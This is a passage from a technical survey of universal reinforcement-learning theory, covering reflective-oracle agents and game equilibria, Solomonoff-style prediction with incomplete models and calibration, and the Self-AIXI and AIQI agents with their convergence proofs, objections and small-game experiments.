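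The class avoids Nachbar's theorem by violating his condition on deterministic policies. Wyeth and colleagues describe a policy that does the opposite at step $t$ of what the $t$th program would do. Every deterministic policy in the class comes from some program on the list, so at some step it takes an action that this policy never takes at that step. Foster and Young's argument doesn't apply either, because it requires changing payoffs by arbitrary real numbers and this class is countable. The way the oracle completes programs that don't halt can also influence the mixture enough to make two actions' values exactly equal.

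### Reaching equilibrium

What the agents do together depends on what they know at the start.

| What the agents know | How they choose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The game and each other's policies | Best response | Exact Nash equilibrium |
| The game, if it is a repeated one | Best policy given their beliefs | Play approaches that of an approximate Nash equilibrium |
| Neither | Best policy given their beliefs | Can stay far from equilibrium |
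| Neither | Thompson sampling | Approximate Nash equilibrium, with probability approaching one |

The result for known repeated games applies Kalai and Lehrer's theorem to the new class. In matching pennies, Bayesian players who care little about later rounds learn to show heads about half the time. A Bayesian always has a deterministic best policy, so the players have no reason of their own to randomize. The randomness comes from the oracle's answers when the two actions are equally good. Leike and colleagues claimed in 2016 that the result for known repeated games followed immediately. Wyeth and colleagues point out that the 2016 paper neither proved it nor constructed the class of policies it requires, and they do both. They also correct the 2016 paper's claim that each player must know that the others are Bayesian.

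Bayesian agents can fail if they also have to learn the game. In an example from the 2016 paper, the matcher repeats the sequence heads, heads, tails, and the mismatcher always shows heads, so the matcher wins two thirds of the rounds. The matcher could win every round by always showing heads, and the mismatcher could win every round by repeating tails, tails, heads. Neither experiments, even though both have a grain of truth, because each has a dogmatic prior under which any change of behaviour probably leads to a reward of 0 forever.

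Thompson sampling prevents this. Its expected shortfall goes to zero in every environment of the class, which now includes any computable game played with other agents of the same kind. Leike and colleagues conclude that for every $\varepsilon > 0$, the probability that an agent's policy is within $\varepsilon$ of a best response approaches one. The proofs are in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*. The game doesn't have to consist of repeated rounds, and the agents don't have to know at the start that other agents exist. With the limit-computable oracle, their policies are also limit computable.

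The agents reach a weaker kind of equilibrium than they would if they knew each other's policies. They learn how the others react only in situations that actually arise, so they may respond badly in a new one. The theorem's equilibrium condition also applies to each policy only from the current history onwards, so the agents can satisfy it even if early experiments have led them all into a permanent trap.

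Wyeth and colleagues also extend the theory to more than two actions and to players with different sets of actions. They find that the prior weights for Thompson sampling must sum to one, and that a program with access to the oracle must be able to calculate them to any accuracy. With Solomonoff's weights, sampling an environment might never finish. The oracle could complete each weight separately, but the completed weights might not sum to one.

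### Learning from incomplete models

*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, a 2026 fellowship project by Damini Kusum, applies the oracle to prediction alone. The forecasts of Solomonoff's ordinary predictor are only limit computable, so a hypothesis that uses them may lie outside its class. With a reflective oracle, any hypothesis that a program can compute from the mixture's forecasts is still in the class. If $\xi$ is the mixture and $\nu$ such a hypothesis, dominance gives

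$$\sum_{t} \ln \frac{\nu(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{\xi(x_t \mid x_{<t})} \;\leq\; (K + C) \ln 2$$

on every sequence, where $K$ is the length of the program that turns $\xi$'s forecasts into $\nu$'s, and $C$ is a constant.

In the earlier example, each arbitrary bit appears twice, as in 00 11 00 00 11. If $\nu$ assigns the same probabilities as $\xi$ to the arbitrary bits and probability 1 to each repetition, the arbitrary bits contribute nothing to the sum, which then equals $\xi$'s total loss on the repeated bits. For a rule of 100 bits, this loss is at most 69 plus a constant, whereas the normalized predictor's total error can be infinite for some patterns.

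The method also works for *incomplete models*, which describe only part of what will happen. A weather model might state that the chance of rain after a rainy day is between 0.6 and 0.8, and make no other claim. The comparison hypothesis $\nu$ takes each of $\xi$'s forecasts and moves it to the nearest value that the model allows. Let $d_t$ be the distance it moves the forecast at step $t$. If the true probabilities always lie within the model's limits, then

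$$2\,\mathbb{E} \sum_t d_t^2 \;\leq\; (K + C) \ln 2,$$

where $K$ is now the length of a program for the limits. The process that generates the weather need not be computable. If $K = 100$, the expected number of forecasts that miss the allowed range by more than 0.1 is at most about 3,500 plus a constant. The bound doesn't show that the forecasts are accurate within the allowed range.

In 2017, Vanessa Kosoy formalized incomplete models as convex sets of probability measures, meaning sets that contain every average of their members. According to Kusum, Kosoy constructed a forecaster that, under certain conditions, converges to every correct model in a countable family. Her models can be more general than ranges for the next symbol. Kusum's theorem covers a narrower kind of model, or its extension to events over a fixed number of future symbols, but it applies directly to a Solomonoff-style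 predictor and bounds the total squared error.

### Calibration on every sequence

A forecaster is *calibrated* if, for example, about 70% of the events to which it gives a probability near 0.7 occur. Any Bayesian expects to be calibrated, but Kusum proves that the reflective mixture is calibrated on every sequence.

Suppose the mixture repeatedly assigns probability 0.7 to a 1, but 80% of those symbols are 1s. A hypothesis that raises this forecast to 0.721 and otherwise copies the mixture would lower log loss by about 0.009 per forecast on average. Its advantage would grow without limit, which dominance rules out. The general proof gives each forecast a weight that changes continuously with its value, so forecasts near the edge of a range count only partly. The result applies to any range whose total weight grows without limit.

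Logical inductors have similar properties, but without regular feedback the theorem only guarantees that their average error keeps returning close to zero. The reflective mixture sees every symbol before forecasting the next, and its average error converges to zero. Calibration alone is a weak property, however, since a forecaster that always assigns probability 1/2 is calibrated on the predictable sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, ....

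Kusum constructs a dominant predictor that contains enough information to reconstruct every hypothesis it dominates, which dominance alone does not guarantee. The predictor stores the hypotheses in its forecasts after the histories 0, 10, 110, 1110, and so on. If a hypothesis gives a 1 the probability $p$ after some history, the predictor's forecast after the corresponding storage history is $1/3 + p/3$. For $p = 0.6$ the stored forecast is 0.533, and multiplying by 3 and subtracting 1 recovers 0.6. No sequence passes through more than one storage history, so replacing the original mixture's forecasts there adds at most $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$ to the total loss. It is unknown whether the original mixture already contains enough information to reconstruct the hypotheses.

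### Choosing and sharing an oracle

Many different oracles are reflective, and the choice between them can determine how agents behave. Suppose two drivers each choose a side of the road and want to choose the same side. One reflective oracle makes both drive on the left, another makes both drive on the right, and a third makes each choose at random, so they collide half the time. The theory gives no reason to prefer any of the three.

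The choice of oracle also affects which hypotheses the class contains. If a program never halts, the oracle can complete it in any way, so every probability measure is computable with some reflective oracle. Some reflective oracles are therefore not limit computable, and none is computable. An approximation to the limit-computable oracle may change its answers at any time, and the convergence theorems give no rates.

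The agents must also share an oracle. If one driver's oracle sends everyone to the left and the other's sends everyone to the right, each confidently expects the other to drive on the same side, and they collide. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for separate agents, though they speculate that it might suit members of a common culture. They consider it more sensible for a single agent that predicts its own behaviour, because the agent can use one oracle for its beliefs about itself and about the world. The true environment doesn't have to use an oracle, as long as it belongs to the hypothesis class.

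## Self-AIXI and AIQI, which learn their own action values

AIXI plans its future actions from scratch after every percept. An agent could instead learn from experience how it usually behaves, and use that to estimate what each action will lead to. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2023) defines such an agent, *Self-AIXI*, which predicts both the world and its own actions. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) defines *AIQI* (Universal AI with Q-Induction), which has no model of the world and predicts only the reward that will follow each action.

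Both agents estimate the action values of their own policy. These estimates can be accurate even when the policy is poor, so the hard part of the theory is showing that learning them leads to good behaviour.

### Improving one step at a time

Self-AIXI has AIXI's mixture $\xi$ over environments and a second mixture $\zeta$ over policies:

$$\zeta(a \mid h) = \sum_\pi \omega(\pi \mid h)\, \pi(a \mid h),$$

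where $\omega(\pi \mid h)$ is the current weight of policy $\pi$. The agent's actions update the weights of the policies, and its percepts update the weights of the environments. Combining the two mixtures gives the value of an action:

$$Q^\zeta_\xi(h,a) = \sum_\pi \sum_\nu \omega(\pi \mid h)\, w(\nu \mid h)\, Q^\pi_\nu(h,a).$$

This is the reward the agent expects if it takes action $a$ now and then behaves as it predicts it will. Self-AIXI takes the action with the highest value, so it maximizes only at the present step, whereas AIXI's formula also has a maximum at every future step.

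The agent chooses an action that is, by its own estimates, at least as good as the behaviour it had predicted, because the highest action value is never below the average. The policy mixture then learns from this choice, so later estimates are based on better behaviour, and the next choices improve on that behaviour.

The three-round card game from the section on joint prediction shows how this can replace planning. In this version, three diamonds still win for certain, but a first-round heart wins with probability 0.2 instead of 0.5. The agent knows the rules but predicts its own later choices as coin flips. It therefore values a first-round diamond at 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.25, which is more than the 0.2 for a heart. In the second round a diamond is worth 0.5 and a heart nothing, and in the third a diamond wins. The agent therefore chooses a diamond each round and wins its first game without planning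 the sequence in advance.

It also learns that it tends to continue with diamonds. If, after $n$ games, it estimates the chance of doing so in each later round as $(n+1)/(n+2)$, the value of starting with a diamond rises to 0.44 after one game, 0.84 after ten and 0.98 after a hundred. AIXI would have calculated a value of 1 before the first game.

Catt and colleagues consider pure planning wasteful because the agent discards its calculations after each step. Practical systems such as the game-playing program MuZero avoid some of this waste by training a network to predict the moves that their search finds. Self-AIXI is meant as a theoretical model of that technique. Self-AIXI is still incomputable if its classes are as large as AIXI's, but on-policy values are usually easier to estimate than the values of an optimal policy.

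### What the convergence theorem assumes

Catt and colleagues' main theorem concerns the histories that Self-AIXI's policy $\pi_S$ produces in any environment $\mu$ of its class:

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi_S}_\mu\big[V^*_\xi(h) - V^{\pi_S}_\xi(h)\big] \to 0.$$

Here $V^*_\xi$ is the highest value achievable under the mixture, which AIXI's policy attains. Self-AIXI should therefore do as well as AIXI in the long run, as measured by AIXI's beliefs.

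The proof first uses Blackwell and Dubins's theorem to show that the agent learns to predict its own actions if the policy class contains $\pi_S$. The agent then predicts that it will take the action with the highest value, so changing one action gains almost nothing.

It remains to show that a policy that no single change can improve much is close to the best policy. For this, Catt and colleagues assume that the agent is *sensible off-policy*. Let $\Delta(h)$ be the shortfall of the policy after history $h$. The assumption is that from some time on,

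$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a \sum_e \xi(e \mid ha)\, \Delta(hae)\Big] \leq (1+\alpha)\, \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(hae)\big] \quad\text{with}\quad 1 + \alpha < \frac{1}{\gamma}.$$

The left side measures the shortfall after the next action that makes it largest, and the right side measures it after the action the agent actually takes. With a discount factor of 0.9, the left side can be at most about 1.11 times the right. If single changes gain at most $\beta$ on average, the expected shortfall is below $\beta/(1 - \gamma(1+\alpha))$. For example, with the same discount factor, $\beta = 0.001$ and $\alpha = 0.05$ give a bound of 0.018. Catt and colleagues conjecture that Self-AIXI satisfies the condition except in exotic classes of environments.

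Two further theorems need more assumptions. Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI also matches AIXI's reward in the true environment if the mixture learns, from data generated by Self-AIXI's policy, to predict what would happen under AIXI's policy. They also prove that Self-AIXI is self-optimizing where this is possible, if the behaviour it predicts for itself becomes nearly as valuable as that of the self-optimizing policies. They had not found interesting classes that meet all the conditions of the second theorem.

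### Wyeth's objections

Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, finds good ideas in the paper but also serious gaps. One is that the theorem requires a policy class that contains Self-AIXI's own policy $\pi_S$, and the paper gives no example. Catt and colleagues note that one can always add the mixture $\xi$ to its own class of environments, and suggest the same approach for policies. Adding $\xi$ leaves the environment mixture unchanged, but adding $\pi_S$ changes the policy mixture and therefore the agent's choices, so the added policy may no longer be the agent's. Wyeth and colleagues closed this gap by constructing suitable classes with reflective oracles. With such an oracle, it makes little difference whether the agent keeps two mixtures or predicts its whole record with one, because each approach dominates the other.

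Wyeth's more serious objection is that the off-policy condition "essentially assumes the conclusion". He illustrates this with a problem called *sink or swim*. An agent on an island would prefer to be on another island nearby. It swims very well, but once in the water it could choose to sink and drown. The best plan is to jump in and swim.

Suppose that the agent gets a reward of 0.5 for each step on the first island, including the step on which it jumps. It gets 1 per step once it reaches the second island, and 0 forever if it drowns. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying is worth 0.5, and jumping and then swimming is worth 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.95. But if the agent assigns only a 20% probability to swimming once it is in the water, it values jumping at 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.23, so it stays.

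If the agent did jump, it would swim, because swimming would then have the higher value. It never learns this, because policies that stay and would swim predict the same actions on the island as policies that stay and would sink, and so staying does not change their relative weights. The agent has a grain of truth about the world and about itself, and it correctly predicts everything it does, but it still falls short by 0.45 forever. Unlike the agent that never pulled lever B, which was wrong about the lever, it is wrong about what it would do after jumping.

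The off-policy condition fails here. The predicted policy falls short of the optimal value by 0.45 after staying and by 0.8 after jumping, where the agent could get 1 but expects 0.2. The ratio of these shortfalls is 1.8, above the limit of 1.11. (Catt and colleagues state the condition for the agent's actual policy, which would swim, but their proof applies it to the policy the agent predicts.) To satisfy the condition, the agent would have to know that it would swim after jumping, without ever having jumped.

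An agent that planned ahead as AIXI does would trust itself to swim. Wyeth points out that this trust also has a drawback. For example, a robot might clean up a nuclear site where radiation in some rooms corrupts its choices. AIXI would keep returning to those rooms, each time planning to behave properly. An agent that predicts its own actions can learn that it misbehaves there, and so stay away.

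Wyeth tried to replace the off-policy condition with a clearer one. If an agent could predict its own behaviour exactly after every possible history, no single change would improve its policy, and the policy would be optimal. He argued that an agent that is almost certain of an exact description of its own behaviour should be nearly optimal. He later marked the theorem as broken, because the agent can still underestimate the value of actions it doesn't take.

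### Predicting returns directly

AIQI predicts its *return*, the discounted sum of its rewards from the present step onwards. It uses neither of Self-AIXI's mixtures. According to Kim and Lee, every agent previously proved optimal in general environments used an explicit model of the environment. Much of practical reinforcement learning is *model-free*, meaning it learns action values or policies directly. An earlier algorithm called Compress and Control also predicted returns, but its analysis covered only Markov decision processes whose state the agent can see.

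A full return depends on infinitely many rewards, so AIQI counts only the next $H$ and rounds the result down to a multiple of $1/M$:

$$z_t = \frac{1}{M}\left\lfloor M\,(1-\gamma) \sum_{k=0}^{H-1} \gamma^k r_{t+k} \right\rfloor.$$

With a discount factor of 0.5, a horizon of 3, and 10 levels, the rewards 1, 0, 1 give a return of 0.5 × (1 + 0 + 0.25) = 0.625, which AIQI records as 0.6.

At step $t$, the agent has not yet seen all the rewards that determine its last $H-1$ returns, so it can't write a return next to every action in its history. AIQI therefore inserts one return every $N$ steps, where $N$ is at least $H$. It has $N$ separate predictors, and predictor $n$ inserts returns at steps $n$, $n+N$, $n+2N$ and so on.

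For example, let $H = 3$ and $N = 5$. At step 11 the agent uses the predictor that inserts returns at steps 1, 6, 11, and so on. The return for step 6 depends on the rewards of steps 6, 7 and 8, which the agent has already seen.

At each step, AIQI does the following:

1. Take the predictor whose turn it is, and give it the history with the returns inserted.
2. For each action $a$, get the predictor's probability $\psi(z \mid h, a)$ for every return level $z$.
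3. Estimate the action's value as $\hat{Q}(h,a) = \sum_z z\, \psi(z \mid h,a)$.
4. With probability $1-\tau$, take the action with the highest estimate. Otherwise, pick an action uniformly at random.

Each predictor is a Bayesian mixture of rules for forecasting returns. Actions and observations serve only as context, so only the returns change the rules' weights.

AIQI in effect treats its whole history as the work of a single policy, estimates the value of that policy's actions, and picks the action with the highest estimate. It does this without simulating the world or planning. The policy changes as the agent learns, but the predictors can learn these changes too if they have a grain of truth.

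### From accurate forecasts to good actions

Kim and Lee prove that, with probability one, AIQI's shortfall eventually stays below any tolerance $\varepsilon$ chosen in advance. They assume each predictor gives positive weight to the true distribution of returns under AIQI's own policy. Dominance and the Blackwell–Dubins theorem then imply that the forecasts of returns converge to the true distribution on the histories AIQI produces.

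AIQI takes the action with the highest estimate except when it explores, so accurate estimates mean that a single change of action can gain little. Let $g$ be this one-step gap and $G$ the full shortfall of AIQI's policy $\pi$:

$$g(h) = \max_a Q^\pi(h,a) - V^\pi(h), \qquad G(h) = V^*(h) - V^\pi(h).$$

The full shortfall is at most the one-step gap plus the largest difference between $Q^*(h,a)$, the value of an action under the best later behaviour, and $Q^\pi(h,a)$. Both values contain the same immediate reward, so they can differ only through what happens from the next step onwards:

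$$G(h_t) \leq g(h_t) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[G(h_{t+1})\big].$$

Applying this inequality $L$ times gives

$$G(h_t) \leq \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} \gamma^l\, \mathbb{E}\big[g(h_{t+l})\big] + \gamma^L.$$

The last term shrinks as $L$ grows, because no shortfall exceeds 1. The rest is a sum of one-step gaps. Its expectations are taken under a hypothetical policy that always takes the action with the largest difference between $Q^*$ and $Q^\pi$, rather than under AIQI's own policy. AIQI's estimates must therefore also be accurate along courses of action that it would hardly ever choose.

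Random exploration makes this possible. With two actions and an exploration rate of 0.001, AIQI takes each action with probability at least 0.0005 at every step. It therefore follows any given plan for $l+1$ steps with probability at least $0.0005^{\,l+1}$. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem covers all future events, including the event that the agent follows this plan. If the overall distance between the predicted and true distributions is below $\beta$, the average forecast error along the plan is at most

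$$\frac{2\beta}{0.0005^{\,l+1}}.$$

The denominator is tiny but fixed, and $\beta$ goes to zero as the agent learns, so the error along the plan also goes to zero. If the agent never explored, the plan could have probability zero, and the theorem would not apply to it.

This argument is also the reason $N$ must be larger than $H$. The proof uses a lookahead of several steps, and the predictor for each of those steps must already have all its earlier returns. In the example with $H = 3$ and $N = 5$, the lookahead from step 11 can reach step 13, whose predictor last inserted a return at step 8. It can't reach step 14, because that predictor needs the return for step 9, which depends on the reward of step 11. In general, the lookahead can extend $N - H$ steps.

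### Parameters for a tolerance of 0.1

The theorem states how to choose AIQI's parameters for a given tolerance. For a discount factor of 0.9 they are

| Parameter | Condition | Value for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration rate $\tau$ | at most $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)/10$ | at most 0.001 |
| Number of return levels $M$ | at least $10/(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))$ | at least 1,000 |
| Horizon $H$ | smallest with $\gamma^H \leq \varepsilon(1-\gamma)/10$ | 66 |
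| Period $N$ | at least $H + \ln(\varepsilon/5)/\ln\gamma$ | at least 104 |

These values divide the tolerance among five sources of error, each contributing at most 0.02. With a period of 104, the chain of inequalities covers 39 steps, and later steps contribute at most $0.9^{39} \approx 0.016$. Rounding the returns contributes 0.02, ignoring rewards beyond the horizon contributes 0.019, and exploration contributes 0.02. The fifth source is forecast error, which must fall to 0.02.

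That last condition makes the guarantee weak in practice. With two actions, the proof guarantees a shortfall of at most 0.1 only once the overall forecast error $\beta$ is down to about $10^{-129}$. The agent might do well much sooner, but the theorem gives no rate of convergence. The data also accumulate slowly, because each of the 104 predictors gets only one return every 104 steps. After a million steps, each has learned from about 9,600 returns.

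### Exploration in Self-AIXI

Kim and Lee apply the same argument to a version of Self-AIXI that picks a random action with probability $\tau$ at each step. If its classes contain the true environment and its own policy, its forecasts of the whole future converge. Exploration extends this accuracy to other courses of action, and the chain of inequalities then bounds the shortfall. Because it models the environment and its own policy, it needs no return levels, horizon or period.

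The proof does not use the off-policy condition. In sink or swim, for instance, an agent with an exploration rate of 0.001 jumps about once in 2,000 steps. Once in the water, it has a one in 2,000 chance of sinking because of exploration, and otherwise it swims.

The result for the exploring agent is stronger than Catt and colleagues' theorem in one way, because it bounds the shortfall in the true environment with probability one. However, it holds only up to a tolerance that depends on the exploration rate. It also doesn't answer Wyeth's objection to the original agent, because that agent doesn't explore.

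### How far the guarantee reaches

Lattimore and Hutter showed that no deterministic agent can achieve a tolerance below 1/4, so AIQI needs some randomness to achieve what it does. AIQI's performance is also within the tolerance of AIXI's, as measured by AIXI's own mixture. If several AIQI agents interact and each has a grain of truth about the others, they converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium with probability one, whereas Thompson sampling agents reach such an equilibrium only with a probability that approaches one.

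The grain-of-truth condition is more demanding for AIQI than for AIXI. AIXI's class needs to contain only the environment, but AIQI's class must contain the distribution of its returns, which also depends on AIQI's policy and therefore on its predictors. Kim and Lee use a reflective oracle to construct a class that satisfies this condition.

The exploration rate must also stay constant. If it shrank, the probability of following a given plan would shrink too, and the bound on the error along that plan might no longer go to zero. With two actions and a constant exploration rate of 0.001, AIQI would have a more than 99% chance of taking a dangerous action at least once in 10,000 steps. As with Thompson sampling, an agent in a permanent trap counts as optimal under the theorem.

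The proof extends to other ways of discounting only if the weights eventually decrease at least as fast as they would with some constant discount factor below 1, so it doesn't cover an agent whose planning horizon grows with its age.

### Learning from another policy's data

AIQI's estimates describe the policy that produced its data. If that policy was not its own, AIQI can fail where AIXI succeeds. Kim and Lee prove this with a game played in short episodes. In one case of their construction, an episode has two steps and the agent chooses between actions 1 and 2:

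| First action | Second action | Reward at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | either | 0.2 |

The data come from a player who chooses the first action at random and follows a 1 with another 1 only 10% of the time. Here, starting with 1 earns 0.1 on average and starting with 2 earns 0.2. AIQI learns these values correctly, so it would start with 2 if it took over. It would then earn about 0.2 in the next episode when it could earn 1. With a discount factor of 0.5, its shortfall at the start of an episode is at least 0.175, however much of the other player's data it has seen.

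AIXI learns the rewards of all the sequences from the same data and plans to play 1 twice. More generally, Hutter's theorem guarantees that AIXI is self-optimizing with such data whenever some policy is. Self-AIXI would be in the same position as AIQI if it treated the recorded actions as its own, because it would expect to play 2 after playing 1. Catt and colleagues' extra assumption about the value of the predicted behaviour excludes cases like this.

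If AIQI had produced the data itself, it would have corrected the mistake. After an exploratory 1, it would learn that playing 1 again yields more reward and would usually do so, which would raise the estimated value of starting with 1.

### Experiments with small games

Both research groups tested approximations of their agents against the AIXI approximation of Veness and colleagues, which predicts with context trees and plans by sampling possible futures. That program chooses actions at random beyond the edge of its search tree. Catt and colleagues replaced these random actions with predictions from a second context-tree model, trained on the agent's own actions. Each program played each game once for 10,000 steps, with 500 sampled futures per step and an exploration rate that started at 0.2 and decayed. The table gives the average reward per step over the last 2,000 steps.

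| Game | Random actions in simulations | Predicted actions in simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese maze | −1.0 | 1.08 |
| Tiger | −0.29 | 0.5 |
| 4×4 grid | 0.0 | 0.24 |
| Kuhn poker | 1.98 | 1.93 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.17 | 0.22 |

The self-model helped in the first three games and made no significant difference in the last two. Catt and colleagues note that the original program also reaches optimal performance with more data and computing time. Each game was run only once, so it is hard to know how much of the difference is due to chance. Both programs still search many steps ahead, so the experiment doesn't test the central idea of Self-AIXI. It shows only that a better guess about the agent's later actions can improve a search.

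Kim and Lee's program does not search. It uses one context-tree model for each of the $N$ predictors and learns only from the returns. Kim and Lee ran it and the AIXI approximation eight times each on three of the same games.

| Game | Horizon and period | Return levels | Futures the AIXI program sampled per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 4 | 9 | 200 |
| Kuhn poker | 2 | 9 | 200 |
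| 4×4 grid | 12 | 13 | 40 |

AIQI's exploration rate started at 0.999 and decayed to a minimum of 0.01. AIQI played for 100,000 steps, while the AIXI program played for 10,000 because each of its steps took much longer. For the same computing time, AIQI earned higher rewards in all three games.

The comparison favours AIQI in some respects. To keep the running time manageable, Kim and Lee shortened the AIXI program's runs and, in the grid game, reduced the number of futures it sampled. They acknowledge that it can play optimally with orders of magnitude more computation. The AIXI program also explored a great deal. In rock-paper-scissors, its exploration rate started at 99.9% and fell by only 0.001% per step, so it was still about 95% at the end of its 5,000-step learning period.

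The theorems don't apply to either group's programs. A context tree of limited depth cannot represent a policy that depends on everything the agent has learned, so the programs lack a grain of truth about themselves. Kim and Lee also set the period equal to the horizon, which leaves out the extra steps their proof needs. They regard those steps as needed only for the proof, and their program learned to play without them.
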